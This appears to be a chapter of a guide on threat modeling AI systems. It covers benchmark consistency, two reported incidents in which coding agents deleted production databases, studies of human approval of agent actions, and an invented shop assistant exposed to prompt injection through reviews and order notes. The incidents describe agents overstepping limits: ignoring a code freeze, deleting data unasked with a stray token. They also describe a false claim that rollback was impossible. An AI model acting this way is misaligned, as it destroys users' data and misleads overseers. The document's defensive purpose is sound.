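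The researchers tested 18 models. The five best answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and reached 100% when any success in four tries counted. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related versions of a question, they averaged 85.8%, and the best scored 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the any-success score and the consistent score ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

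The researchers built the benchmark from questions that models had already got wrong, so these figures don't measure error rates in everyday use. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than with text. A recruiting tool may therefore be more consistent than these results suggest when it reads typed CVs, but not necessarily when it reads scans.

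Which score matters depends on how people use the system. A programmer who asks for four drafts and keeps the best one can rely on the any-success score. But an agent that has to get ten steps right in a row needs each step to be reliable. With a 97% success rate per step and independent errors, it would finish without a mistake only 74% of the time.

For the recruiting tool, consistency is also a matter of fairness, since two applicants with the same qualifications should get about the same score. The team could test this by adding three variants of each CV to the set, with a different name, layout or order of jobs, and passing the group only if all four scores agree. This test would be harder to pass than one based on an average, and it would catch a tool that scores most people correctly but gives the same person a different score when the font changes.

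## Operational use: coding agents that deleted production databases

An AI tool can pass fair tests and still do damage if people connect it to something the tests left out. In July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents deleted two companies' production databases, the live databases that hold customers' data. Neither case involved an attacker, and both companies eventually got their data back.

### Replit and the code freeze

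Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. In July 2025 he tried out Replit by making an app for SaaStr's members. Replit's agent builds and publishes software from chat requests. About nine days in, Lemkin declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his approval. The agent ran destructive commands anyway and deleted the live database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executives' records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

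The agent could do this because Replit used a single database for both testing and live data. SaaStr accepts some of the blame because it never considered that possibility.

The agent then wrote, falsely, that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, was impossible. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's July 19 post saying that the rollback had worked. The next day he tried another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds.

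Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged in a post reproduced by NDTV that an agent in development had deleted production data, which he wrote "should never be possible". He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, a refund and a postmortem. TechTarget reports that he also said the agent lacked the right internal documentation, which may explain the false statement about rollback.

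### PocketOS and the domain token

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing. The agent ran in Cursor, a programming tool, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes that the agent then hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete storage. The agent sent one request, and nine seconds later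 the production volume was gone.

The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, which Crane confirmed.

Crane blames Cursor, whose advertised guardrails didn't stop the agent, and Railway, whose API deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token had access to the whole account, although Railway also offered narrower ones, and Abdelwahab admits the setup page didn't make the choice obvious. Crane is wrong to say that every Railway token has full power, but the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists are limited to a workspace, a project or an environment,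 not to a task such as managing domains. A token for the production environment could presumably still have deleted the volume.

The two also disagree about backups. Crane, citing Railway's documentation, wrote that deleting the volume had deleted its backups too. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable, and Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. Crane couldn't see this at the time, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

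Users who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume on April 13, eleven days before PocketOS did. In that customer's support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explains that the 48-hour window doesn't apply to the API. Railway (2026) announced on May 1 that the window now covers API deletions too.

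### The agents' own explanations

News reports widely quoted the confessions that both agents generated. The Replit agent's output described it as panicking when database queries came back empty. The Cursor agent's output listed the safety rules the agent had broken and described its belief that the deletion would affect only staging as a guess.

The agents' own explanations are weak evidence of the cause. A model generates them afterwards, when asked, and they can be plausible but inaccurate. The Replit agent was wrong even about rollback, which could be checked. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which discusses both cases, recommends reconstructing events from logs, database records and backups instead of the agent's account. For a threat model, the cause matters less than the fact that both agents had the access they needed to delete live data.

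### Causes that a threat model could have listed

| Cause | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Access wider than the task | The agent could change live data while building an app | A token for managing domains could delete storage |
| No division between test and live systems | One database served both | Staging was separate, but the token also reached production |
| Backups within reach of the same credential | Rollback still worked | The customer's backups disappeared from view, but off-site copies survived |
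| An instruction where a permission was needed | The freeze was only text in the chat | The rule against destructive commands was only text in the prompt |
| Approval by habit | No sign of it | No sign of it |

A team could have found the first three by asking what damage each credential within the agent's reach would allow at worst. Those credentials have to include any in files the agent can open, as well as the ones someone gave it for the task. PocketOS might have listed every tool it had connected to Cursor and still missed a token in an unrelated file.

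As with prompt injection, developers can enforce a limit with code but not with an instruction. An instruction's wording can also leave gaps. The rule the Cursor agent quoted prohibits destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code. The agent deleted the volume with a web request, which the rule's literal wording doesn't cover.

An agent can also lose an instruction from its context. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent that deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta. She had told it to wait for her approval. By her account, the agent lost that instruction when it summarized a long conversation to save space. An email program that refused deletions without her approval would have blocked them anyway, and would also help if a hostile email misled the agent.

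Crane points out that he was using what he considered the best model available, so a vendor couldn't tell him to buy a better one. Newer models have made similar mistakes. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that in July Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. Newer models may make such mistakes less often, but these cases can't show that, because nobody knows how many similar tasks went well.

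### Three patterns of accidental misuse

Microsoft lists three common ways people accidentally cause harm with AI systems. They may overestimate the system's intelligence, over-rely on wrong output, or put the system to unintended use. Unintended use includes both using the system for something it wasn't designed for and assuming it has safeguards that it lacks.

Lemkin clearly over-relied on the agent when he believed its statement that his data was gone. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already said that rollback covered database changes, so he could have checked. He told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a statement. His over-reliance made the recovery harder but didn't cause the deletion, since he hadn't accepted any output that led to it.

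The assumption about safeguards fits both deletions better. Lemkin assumed that testing and live data were separate, and Crane assumed that a token for domains could only manage domains. The other half of "unintended use" doesn't fit, because Replit advertised its product to people with no programming experience who wanted to publish working apps, and Lemkin used it for that purpose.

Overestimating the agents partly explains these deletions. Lemkin seems to have expected repeated warnings to restrain the agent, and Crane relied on written safety rules, but vendors had encouraged both of them. A team that records these deletions only as user error would retrain its users and leave the shared database and the account-wide token in place.

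### How much a human approval is worth

The obvious remedy is to make a person approve anything destructive, and Microsoft recommends this for irreversible actions. How well this works depends heavily on how often the person has to approve something.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its coding agent. Most of the commands are probably safe, and a careful reviewer would approve those too, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence, because most of them approved a planted dangerous command. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

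The testers may have been less careful than they would be with their employer's database, because they had nothing of their own to lose in a test environment. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful.

Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. The testers refused 143, but the automatic check would have allowed only 6 of those. Using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the automatic check alone. A person might do better if shown only the few commands for which the check's result was uncertain, but the experiment didn't test that.

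Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

Many people turn approval off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed every action in advance. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. Some reports had both problems. All 290 are reports of damage, so they can't show how often approval prevents it.

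The command that deleted PocketOS's data would have made a poor approval prompt. It consisted of a web address, a token and an instruction to delete a volume whose ID began with "3d2c42fb". It didn't include the word "production", so someone working on a staging task could have read all of it and approved it.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission requests should show whether the user can recover from an action. For PocketOS, a useful request would have named the production database and shown that Railway offered no undo. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, such as a text message to the owner. Both would work best if they were rare. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference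 suggests that people read some requests.

Replit's current design puts approval at a similar point. According to Replit, the agent can no longer modify the production database and can only read a copy of it. The agent can still change the structure of the test database, and those changes reach the production database when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy, and waits for approval. A careless click can still delete data. For example, publishing deletes a column's data if the agent has renamed the column and the user doesn't confirm the rename. But the user makes this decision once per release and sees a description of the possible loss.

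### Questions to ask about use

The two cases suggest asking who relies on the system, including people who have never heard of it. A driver at a rental counter did not know that PocketOS used a coding agent. Applicants also never see the recruiting tool's score that decides whether they get an interview.

The team should then ask what it can undo, and for how long. Railway's 48-hour recovery window would have spared PocketOS a terrible weekend, but if an agent deletes a volume at 5 PM on a Friday, the window closes at 5 PM on Sunday, possibly before anyone is back at work. The window also covers only deleted volumes, so the team would need another way to recover if an agent logged in to the database and deleted every row. The only way to know whether a backup works is to restore it, and the team should do this with a credential that the agent can't reach. For the recruiting tool, the team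 can cancel a wrongly booked interview but can't unsend a rejection.

It also matters who notices a problem and whether near misses count as incidents. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had turned off approval for individual commands on machines that held production credentials. Two of their agents deleted tables from live systems. Both tables were temporary, and a developer had meant to rebuild them, so the organization didn't treat the deletions as incidents. Only the choice of tables prevented a serious loss. This anecdote doesn't show how common such setups are, but a team can search its own logs for similar cases.

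Finally, someone has to be able to stop the agent. Nobody could have stepped in during the nine seconds it took to delete PocketOS's database, and Lemkin's freeze depended on the agent following it. A stop mechanism has to work outside the model, for example by revoking the agent's credentials or delaying the deletion.

### When use spreads

The answers to these questions can change while the software stays the same. Lemkin built a prototype in a few hours, and a shared database did little harm at that stage. Within days the project held records of more than a thousand real people. An accurate threat model of the prototype would have been out of date by then, although neither Replit nor Lemkin had made a change that looked like a security decision.

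Railway had a similar problem on a larger scale. It designed its API for engineers and their scripts, and instant deletion was reasonable when the caller knew what it was deleting. Abdelwahab writes that many customers now reach Railway through an agent, so the assumptions behind the API hold less well.

Such access has also spread beyond programming. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly erased a finished season.

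A tool's use can also spread in much less dramatic ways. Suppose another department starts using the recruiting tool's scores to decide which current employees to lay off. The team tested the tool on applicants' CVs, and the recruiter who used to check the reasons isn't involved. The tool's code, prompt and model are the same, so no technical change prompts a review. The team would need to ask for a review whenever the tool gets a new group of users, a new kind of data or a new credential.

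## A worked example: a shop's support assistant before and after three changes

An online shop sells camping equipment and uses an AI assistant to answer its customers. The shop and its figures are invented. The assistant handles 20,000 conversations a day. It retrieves help pages and customer reviews, reads the notes on an order when a question requires them, and can refund up to €50 without a person's approval. It passed all 300 test cases before it went live. The team's threat model is fairly good when they finish it, but three routine changes then make parts of it false.

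### Parts, flows and boundaries

The outside parties are the customers, the reviewers, the couriers and the company that supplies the model. The processes are the chat page, prompt assembly, the model and the refund service, which is ordinary payment software. The data stores hold help pages, reviews, orders with their notes, and logs of past conversations. These flows cross a boundary:

| Flow | Who controls what crosses | Policy | What enforces it |
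|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's messages and attachments to context | The customer | Customers may ask anything but see only their own orders | Login check in code |
| Reviews to context | Anyone who has bought something | Reviews describe products and never direct the assistant | A label in the prompt template, and the refund lock |
| Order notes to context | Customers, gift buyers, couriers and warehouse staff | Notes help only with delivery questions | An instruction in the system prompt, and the refund lock |
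| Model to refund service | Whoever influences the model's output | At most €50, to the original payment method | Code |
| Answer to customer's screen | Whoever influences the model's output | No outside links or images | Code in the chat page |
| Model supplier to shop | The supplier | One pinned version | The version name in each request |
| Test results to release | The team | A new version must pass every case | The release script |

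Under the refund lock, once a review or an order note has entered a conversation, the refund service stops paying out at the model's request and passes the case to a member of staff. A stranger's text can still influence an answer, but it can't release money. The assistant meets two of Willison's three conditions for data theft because it holds private data and reads untrusted text. The chat page's ban on outside links and images blocks the obvious way to send that data out.

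### How the assistant really works

Microsoft warns that threat modeling only works on the system as it actually operates, and lists six questions a team should answer. The shop's team answered each one first from the design document, then from logs and conversations with support staff.

| Microsoft's question | Design document | Logs and staff |
|---|---|---|
| How do people use it? | They ask about orders | One conversation in ten is about choosing or using a product |
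| How does the context come together? | System prompt, question and help pages | Reviews also enter when someone asks what a product is like |
| Which outside data enters, and on what assumptions? | Help pages, which staff write | Strangers write the reviews, and four groups of people write order notes |
| Which tools can it call? | Order lookup, note lookup and refunds up to €50 | The €50 limit applies to each refund, so one order can have several |
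| Does it act only when asked? | Yes | It also offers refunds to people who merely complain |
| Where must a person approve, and what enforces that? | Staff approve refunds above €50 | Code enforces this, but nobody approves smaller refunds |

The answer about tools exposed an ordinary programming mistake. A customer with a €400 tent could have asked for €50 eight times, so the team changed the code to apply the limit to each order. The first answer led to a threat that nobody had listed, because some customers ask about gas stoves.

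### PHANTOM-B's eight items

PHANTOM-B is Shostack's checklist for the parts of a system that contain a language model. Its name is made from the first letters of eight threats. Shostack expects teams to keep using STRIDE for the system as a whole.

| Item | Meaning | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The model treats input as an instruction | A review or order note asks for refunds |
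| Hallucination | Output conflicts with facts, math or common sense | The assistant promises 90 days for returns when the limit is 30 |
| Anthropomorphization | People attribute human traits to the model | The system prompt asks the model to be wary of liars, and the team counts this as a control |
| Non-explainability | Nobody can justify an output | A customer asks why she got no refund when her neighbor did |
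| Training issues | The training data contains errors or planted material | The model has learned bad stove advice from the web |
| Over-reliance | People accept output unchecked because checking costs time or money | Nobody looks at refunds below €50 |
| Missing security engineering | Ordinary security work is absent | The refund limit applied to the wrong thing |
| Biases | Output is skewed for some groups | People who write with mistakes get fewer refunds |

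Shostack illustrates prompt injection with an expense claim that includes a story about a grandmother who found it better to approve out-of-policy expenses than to argue. He expects the claim to go through if a language model handles it without other controls. The shop's refunds are open to the same trick.

Anthropomorphization is the least familiar item on the list. People expect "do not do X" to work on a model because it usually works on a person. Shostack wonders whether mentioning X might make the model more likely to do it, but he offers no experiment. The shop doesn't need to answer that question. The team can stop counting the sentence about liars as a control and check which controls remain.

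Because the model's decisions are not explainable, the shop logs the full context and the model version for each one. The model's own explanation of a refund would be as unreliable as the coding agents' accounts of their mistakes, but the logs at least let a person see what information the model had.

To check whether customers' writing ability biases the assistant's refund decisions, the team could test it with pairs of messages that state the same facts but differ in spelling. This is fairer than comparing refund rates between customers who write fluently and those who don't, because the two groups may buy different things and have different complaints.

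The stove advice could belong under hallucination, training issues or over-reliance. The overlap doesn't matter, because Shostack intends the items as prompts for finding threats, not for sorting them. He also leaves out defenses on purpose, since they change faster than the threats. In his comparison table, he rates PHANTOM-B as easy to learn and use, but it is his own tool. None of the eight items mentions the tests a team bases its confidence on, so the last flow in the shop's table needs a separate question.

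### Seven threats

AWS's *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk* recommends writing each threat as a sentence in a fixed pattern that covers who acts, what they need first, what they do, what happens as a result and what it harms. For the shop, one sentence is: "A reviewer with an account can plant an instruction in a review, which leads to refunds for people who ask about that product, at the shop's expense." The pattern also works for accidents if the person who acts can be an honest reviewer. AWS suggests at least one control to prevent each threat and one to detect it.

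The team added a column for the evidence behind each response, and put the threats in order of impact.

| Threat | Boundary | Impact | Response | Evidence relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous stove advice: the assistant says a stove is safe to use inside a tent | Reviews to context; answer to screen | Carbon monoxide poisoning, possibly death | Keep stove and heater reviews out of the context; show a staff-written warning when a customer types a word such as "stove"; staff read these conversations daily | The code for both rules; 20 stove questions in the test set |
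| Leaked order note | Notes to context; answer to screen | Someone learns a gate code, a gift buyer's address or a staff remark | Fetch notes only for delivery questions; search the logs weekly | Staff read 200 conversations that contained notes and found no leak |
| Unequal refunds | Model to refund service | Unfair and possibly unlawful treatment | Test paired messages; compare outcomes monthly | 40 pairs, with the same outcome within each pair |
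| Planted review | Reviews to context | Up to €50 an order, for many customers | Refund lock; alert when refunds cluster on one product | The lock's code; 15 hostile cases |
| Instruction in an order note | Notes to context | Up to €50 an order | Refund lock; alert when a note mentions refunds | The lock's code; 15 hostile cases |
| Refund by persuasion: a customer talks the assistant into an undeserved refund | Customer's messages to context; model to refund service | Up to €50 an order | Limit per order; staff check five refunds a day | The limit's code; 20 hostile cases |
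| Invented policy | Answer to screen | The shop keeps a false promise or disappoints a customer | Show the help page beside the answer; tag complaints | 250 ordinary test cases |

### What 300 clean tests allow

A run of 300 cases without a failure is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1%, by the 3/n rule from the section on evaluation sets. At 20,000 conversations a day, a 1% rate would mean 200 failures. If each one were a full wrongful refund, the shop would lose €10,000 a day.

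This is an upper limit. The true rate could be close to zero, and most failures would cost less than €50. The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble live conversations, which is only partly true because the team wrote 50 of the 300 as attacks. The results for the 250 ordinary cases alone are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.2%, and those for the 50 attacks are consistent with up to 6% of similar attacks succeeding.

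Suppose the shop wants to show that it will lose no more than €500 a day. That allows at most 10 wrongful full refunds in 20,000 conversations, or 0.05%, and to show this the team would need about 6,000 test cases with no wrongful refunds. Setting a daily ceiling in the refund service takes less work. The assistant normally makes about 100 refunds a day, worth €2,000 in total, so the team sets the ceiling at €3,000. Once refunds reach that amount, staff handle the rest. The ceiling limits the loss however badly the model behaves. Someone could use up the allowance early in the day and make honest customers wait, but the shop accepts that risk.

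### Whether to multiply impact by likelihood

Microsoft recommends prioritizing threats by impact and using likelihood to choose the response. Frequent failures need automatic controls, while rare but severe ones may need escalation to a person. Teams often rank risks by multiplying impact by likelihood, but Microsoft argues that this fails for systems used on a massive scale, because a small likelihood makes a severe threat look unimportant even though rare events will happen.

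The shop can test this on two of its threats. These are the team's guesses before any controls.

| | Dangerous stove advice | Refund by persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per conversation | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Expected cases a year | 18 | 1,825 |
| Likelihood score × impact score, each from 1 to 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 4 × 2 = 8 |

Multiplying the scores ranks the loss of a few euros above a possible death, which is the error Microsoft describes. But much of the error comes from the scores themselves. Dangerous advice has a likelihood score of 1, even though the assistant would give it about once every 20 days.

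A more careful calculation uses yearly amounts. At €20 each, the undeserved refunds cost about €36,500 a year. Suppose the shop counts a death as a loss of €3 million. If one dangerous stove answer in 100 led to a death, the expected loss would be about €550,000 a year, and those answers would rank above the refunds. If the rate were one in 10,000, the expected loss would be about €5,500, and the refunds would rank first. Nobody at the shop knows which rate is closer. Ranking by impact avoids the need to know. That seems a better reason for Microsoft's rule than scale alone, since an event that happens once in a million conversations would occur at this shop only every 50 days.

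Ranking by impact alone has drawbacks too, because it gives no order among several threats that could each kill someone, and an imaginative team can connect almost any wrong answer to a death. The shop also can't use it to decide how much to spend. AWS mentions likelihood and impact together as one basis for choosing controls. A guide from ETSI, a European standards body, combines them with the organization's tolerance for risk. The guide's example rates indirect prompt injection high for a recruitment chatbot and low for one that summarizes internal documents. The shop can use impact to decide which threats to examine first, and yearly estimates to decide what each control is worth.

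Microsoft's advice about the response also needs care here. About 60 conversations a day mention stoves or heaters, few enough for staff to read, but they read them the next morning, and the customer may be cooking that night. The fixed warning has to appear immediately, even though the failure is rare. Microsoft also tells teams to decide what a system should never do and to rethink any feature they can't defend. For this shop, that meant giving up stove reviews as a source for the assistant, which was a small loss.

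### Three changes

The team then makes three changes, a month apart, and keeps all of them. In the next table, "false" means that something in the entry is no longer true, and "unsupported" means that the entry may still be true but the old evidence no longer covers it.

| Entry | New model version | Order notes in every context | Refreshed test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous stove advice | False for photos | Holds | Test evidence mostly gone |
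| Leaked order note | False | False | No further change |
| Unequal refunds | Unsupported | Unsupported, with a new cause | No further change |
| Planted review | Holds | Holds | Holds, on the lock alone |
| Instruction in an order note | Holds | False | Unsupported as well |
| Refund by persuasion | Holds | Holds | Unsupported, apart from the limits in code |
| Invented policy | Holds | Holds | Holds, with slightly better evidence |

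### A new model version

The supplier announces the retirement of the pinned version, so the team moves to its successor, leaving the code, template and diagram unchanged. The new version passes all 300 tests, as the old one did, so none of those cases regressed. If the average score had only risen, gains on some cases could have hidden regressions on others.

The leaked-note entry relied on the model to fetch notes only for delivery questions. The old model fetched them in about 400 conversations a day. The new model is more thorough and fetches them in 1,500, often when somebody has only asked for an invoice. The code doesn't prevent this, because the policy was just a sentence in the system prompt. The 200 conversations that staff read also came from the old model. The refund lock still works, but it now sends many more refunds to staff.

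The evidence about unequal refunds also comes from the old model. Rerunning the 40 pairs takes a few minutes, but they aren't part of the 300 cases, so the release script doesn't run them and somebody has to remember to do it.

The new version can also read images. Customers have always been able to attach photos of damaged goods, and prompt assembly passed them to the model, but the old version ignored them. Now a customer can send a picture of a stove in a tent and ask, "Is this all right?" The warning doesn't appear because the customer hasn't typed any of the words that trigger it. A photo can also contain written instructions, and the refund lock doesn't account for photos.

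In its guide, ETSI tells teams to include a model's unused abilities in the threat model and to block those the product doesn't need. Until the shop has tested the assistant with photos, it could send them only to staff.

### Order notes in every context

Customers complain that the assistant asks for delivery details they have already given. An engineer adds two lines to the prompt template, and from then on every context includes the order's notes.

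Within the hour, every refund is waiting for a member of staff. The lock is working as designed, because every conversation now contains a note. The engineer exempts notes from the lock, and refunds go through without staff again. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but the main defense against an instruction in an order note is gone.

Some people who can exploit this never open the chat. A note that a gift buyer writes at checkout can enter the recipient's conversation weeks later, and so can a courier's note. The customer is the most likely attacker because she can write the note herself and then collect the refund.

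Leaks become a bigger problem too. Finding no leaks in 200 conversations was consistent with a leak rate of up to 1.5%. When the assistant fetched notes 400 times a day, that meant up to about 6 leaks a day. At 20,000 conversations a day, the same limit would allow up to 300. The limit may no longer apply, because the 200 conversations were about delivery and most of the new ones aren't.

There is a new threat that involves no attacker. Warehouse staff write remarks such as "third complaint, probably trying it on", and these remarks are now in the model's context when it decides on a refund. An employee's guess can cost a customer €30, and the customer has no way to find out why.

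The team could go back to fetching notes on request. It might be better to turn delivery instructions into fixed fields, such as "leave with neighbor: yes". Prompt assembly could then include those fields in every prompt and leave out the free text, and the lock could cover notes again.

### A refreshed test set

Many of the 300 test cases mention products the shop no longer sells. The team replaces the whole set with 300 recent conversations, chosen at random and checked by hand. The assistant passes them all, so the results page again shows no failures in 300 cases.

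The evidence on everyday questions has improved slightly. There are now 300 ordinary cases instead of 250, so the upper limit on the failure rate falls from 1.2% to 1%. But there are no longer any hostile cases. The previous 50 put an upper limit of 6% on the rate of successful attacks, and without them the results don't rule out any rate.

The stove questions have nearly disappeared as well, though nobody decided to remove them. The old set had 20. A random sample of 300 should contain about one, because only about 60 of the shop's 20,000 daily conversations mention stoves or heaters. Random sampling reflects an ordinary day, so it leaves out most of the conversations that could lead to serious harm.

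Customers notice no difference because the running assistant has not changed. As with the recruiting tool's deleted CVs, the new threat is that a later version might obey hostile text. After the engineer exempted notes from the lock, the 15 hostile notes were the only remaining check on whether the assistant would obey an instruction in a note.

The team could have kept the hostile cases and updated the product names. It could also report results by group and have the release script reject any group with too few cases.

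### What should trigger a review

The entries that survived best relied on code, such as the refund limit. Those that failed relied on the model's habits, on how rarely a source entered the context, or on particular tests. A team needs a way to notice when something an entry relies on no longer holds.

Trail of Bits' *Continuous TRAIL*, advice from a security company to its clients, gives four signs that a threat model needs an update:

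- a new component
- a new trust zone, meaning a group of components that share the same level of access
- a new threat actor, such as a new user role
- a new connection that crosses from one trust zone to another

These work well for ordinary software. At the shop, though, the new model replaces an old component, and the new tests add nothing to the diagram. The diagram already had an arrow from the notes into the context, so a strict reader would find nothing new there either.

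Official guidance on AI covers more. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard that grew out of the code, keeps the code's wording on updates almost unchanged.

| Change | What the code and the standard ask for |
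|---|---|
| New model version | Developers and operators shall re-run evaluations on a released model they intend to use. Operators shall tell users before a model update. Developers should treat a major update as a new model and test its security again. |
| Order notes in every context | Threat modeling shall address risks that arise when someone adds or updates a setting or configuration option. Developers should keep a log of changes to prompts. |
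| Refreshed test set | Both ask for version control of AI assets and protection of sensitive test data, but neither clearly makes an edited test a reason to review the threat model. |

The clause about settings is the most useful one for the shop. Both documents elsewhere count prompts as part of a model's configuration, so it is fair to read the clause as covering a two-line template edit. A review of the threat model is required after a configuration change, while regular reviews are only recommended.

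Trail of Bits also offers something that would have caught all three changes. It advises teams to keep a current list of security-relevant assumptions, and to ask whether each new connection violates one. The shop can ask the same question about every change, with the evidence column as its list. Working through that column gives these triggers:

- a new model version, or a notice that the supplier will retire the current one
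- a new source of text in the context, or an old source that enters more often
- an exemption from any check in code
- the loss of a group of test cases, or a new grader or pass mark
- a new tool, a new credential or a higher limit
- a new group of users, or a new use for the output
- refunds, complaints or handovers to staff outside their normal range

AWS also treats news of new attacks as a reason to update the threat model. Trail of Bits suggests keeping the model beside the code, so that an engineer who edits the template can update the threat model in the same step.

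### The cost of reviewing every edit

Suppose the shop makes 400 edits a year to its prompts, settings and tests. A full review takes three people half a day, or 12 hours of work. Reviewing every edit this way would take 4,800 hours, roughly what three employees work in a year. No small shop will do that, and if a manager insists, people will soon sign the review form without reading it.

ETSI's guide leaves room for something lighter. It lets the risk determine what "regularly" means, from continuous checks to annual ones, and one of its examples is a small retailer with a chatbot. The shop could divide its reviews like this:

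| Review | Changes | What happens | Edits a year | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic only | Wording, help pages and other small edits | Software runs every test, counts the cases in each group and compares a sample context with an approved copy | 340 | Almost none |
| Short | Changes to what enters the context, to a check in code or to a group of tests | The same checks, then two people spend half an hour on the entries whose evidence might be affected | 50 | 50 |
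| Full | A new model version, tool, group of users or higher limit | The same checks, then three people go through Shostack's four questions again | 10 | 120 |

This takes 170 hours instead of 4,800. Software should choose the level of review based on which file changed, because the author of an edit usually wants to finish quickly. Under this scheme, the new model would have had a full review and the other two changes short ones. Half an hour is probably enough to notice that the lock no longer covers notes.

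The scheme would miss a harmful edit whose wording looks harmless. Suppose someone adds, "Be warm, and take customers at their word." This looks like a change of tone, as Grok's instruction to mirror a post did, so only the automatic checks apply. The assistant passes all 300 tests but starts accepting more hardship stories without evidence.

If undeserved refunds double from 5 to 10 a day, the daily total rises from about 100 to 105. Chance often moves the total by 10, so no alarm would go off that day. Over a month, the shop would make 150 more refunds than the usual 3,000, which is more than chance would normally explain. Staff who check five refunds a day would find about 14 undeserved ones that month, compared with 7 or 8 before. The shop would probably notice, but only after several weeks.

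The scheme also misses threats that don't come from an edit, such as a post on a camping forum explaining which story gets a refund. The alerts on refunds and complaints may catch that, and a full review every few months gives the team another chance to find it.

The shop could also give a short review to a random 1 in 20 of the small edits, which would add about 17 hours a year. Any particular bad edit would still have a 95% chance of getting through, so the sample is mainly useful for checking whether the software is putting edits in the right group.
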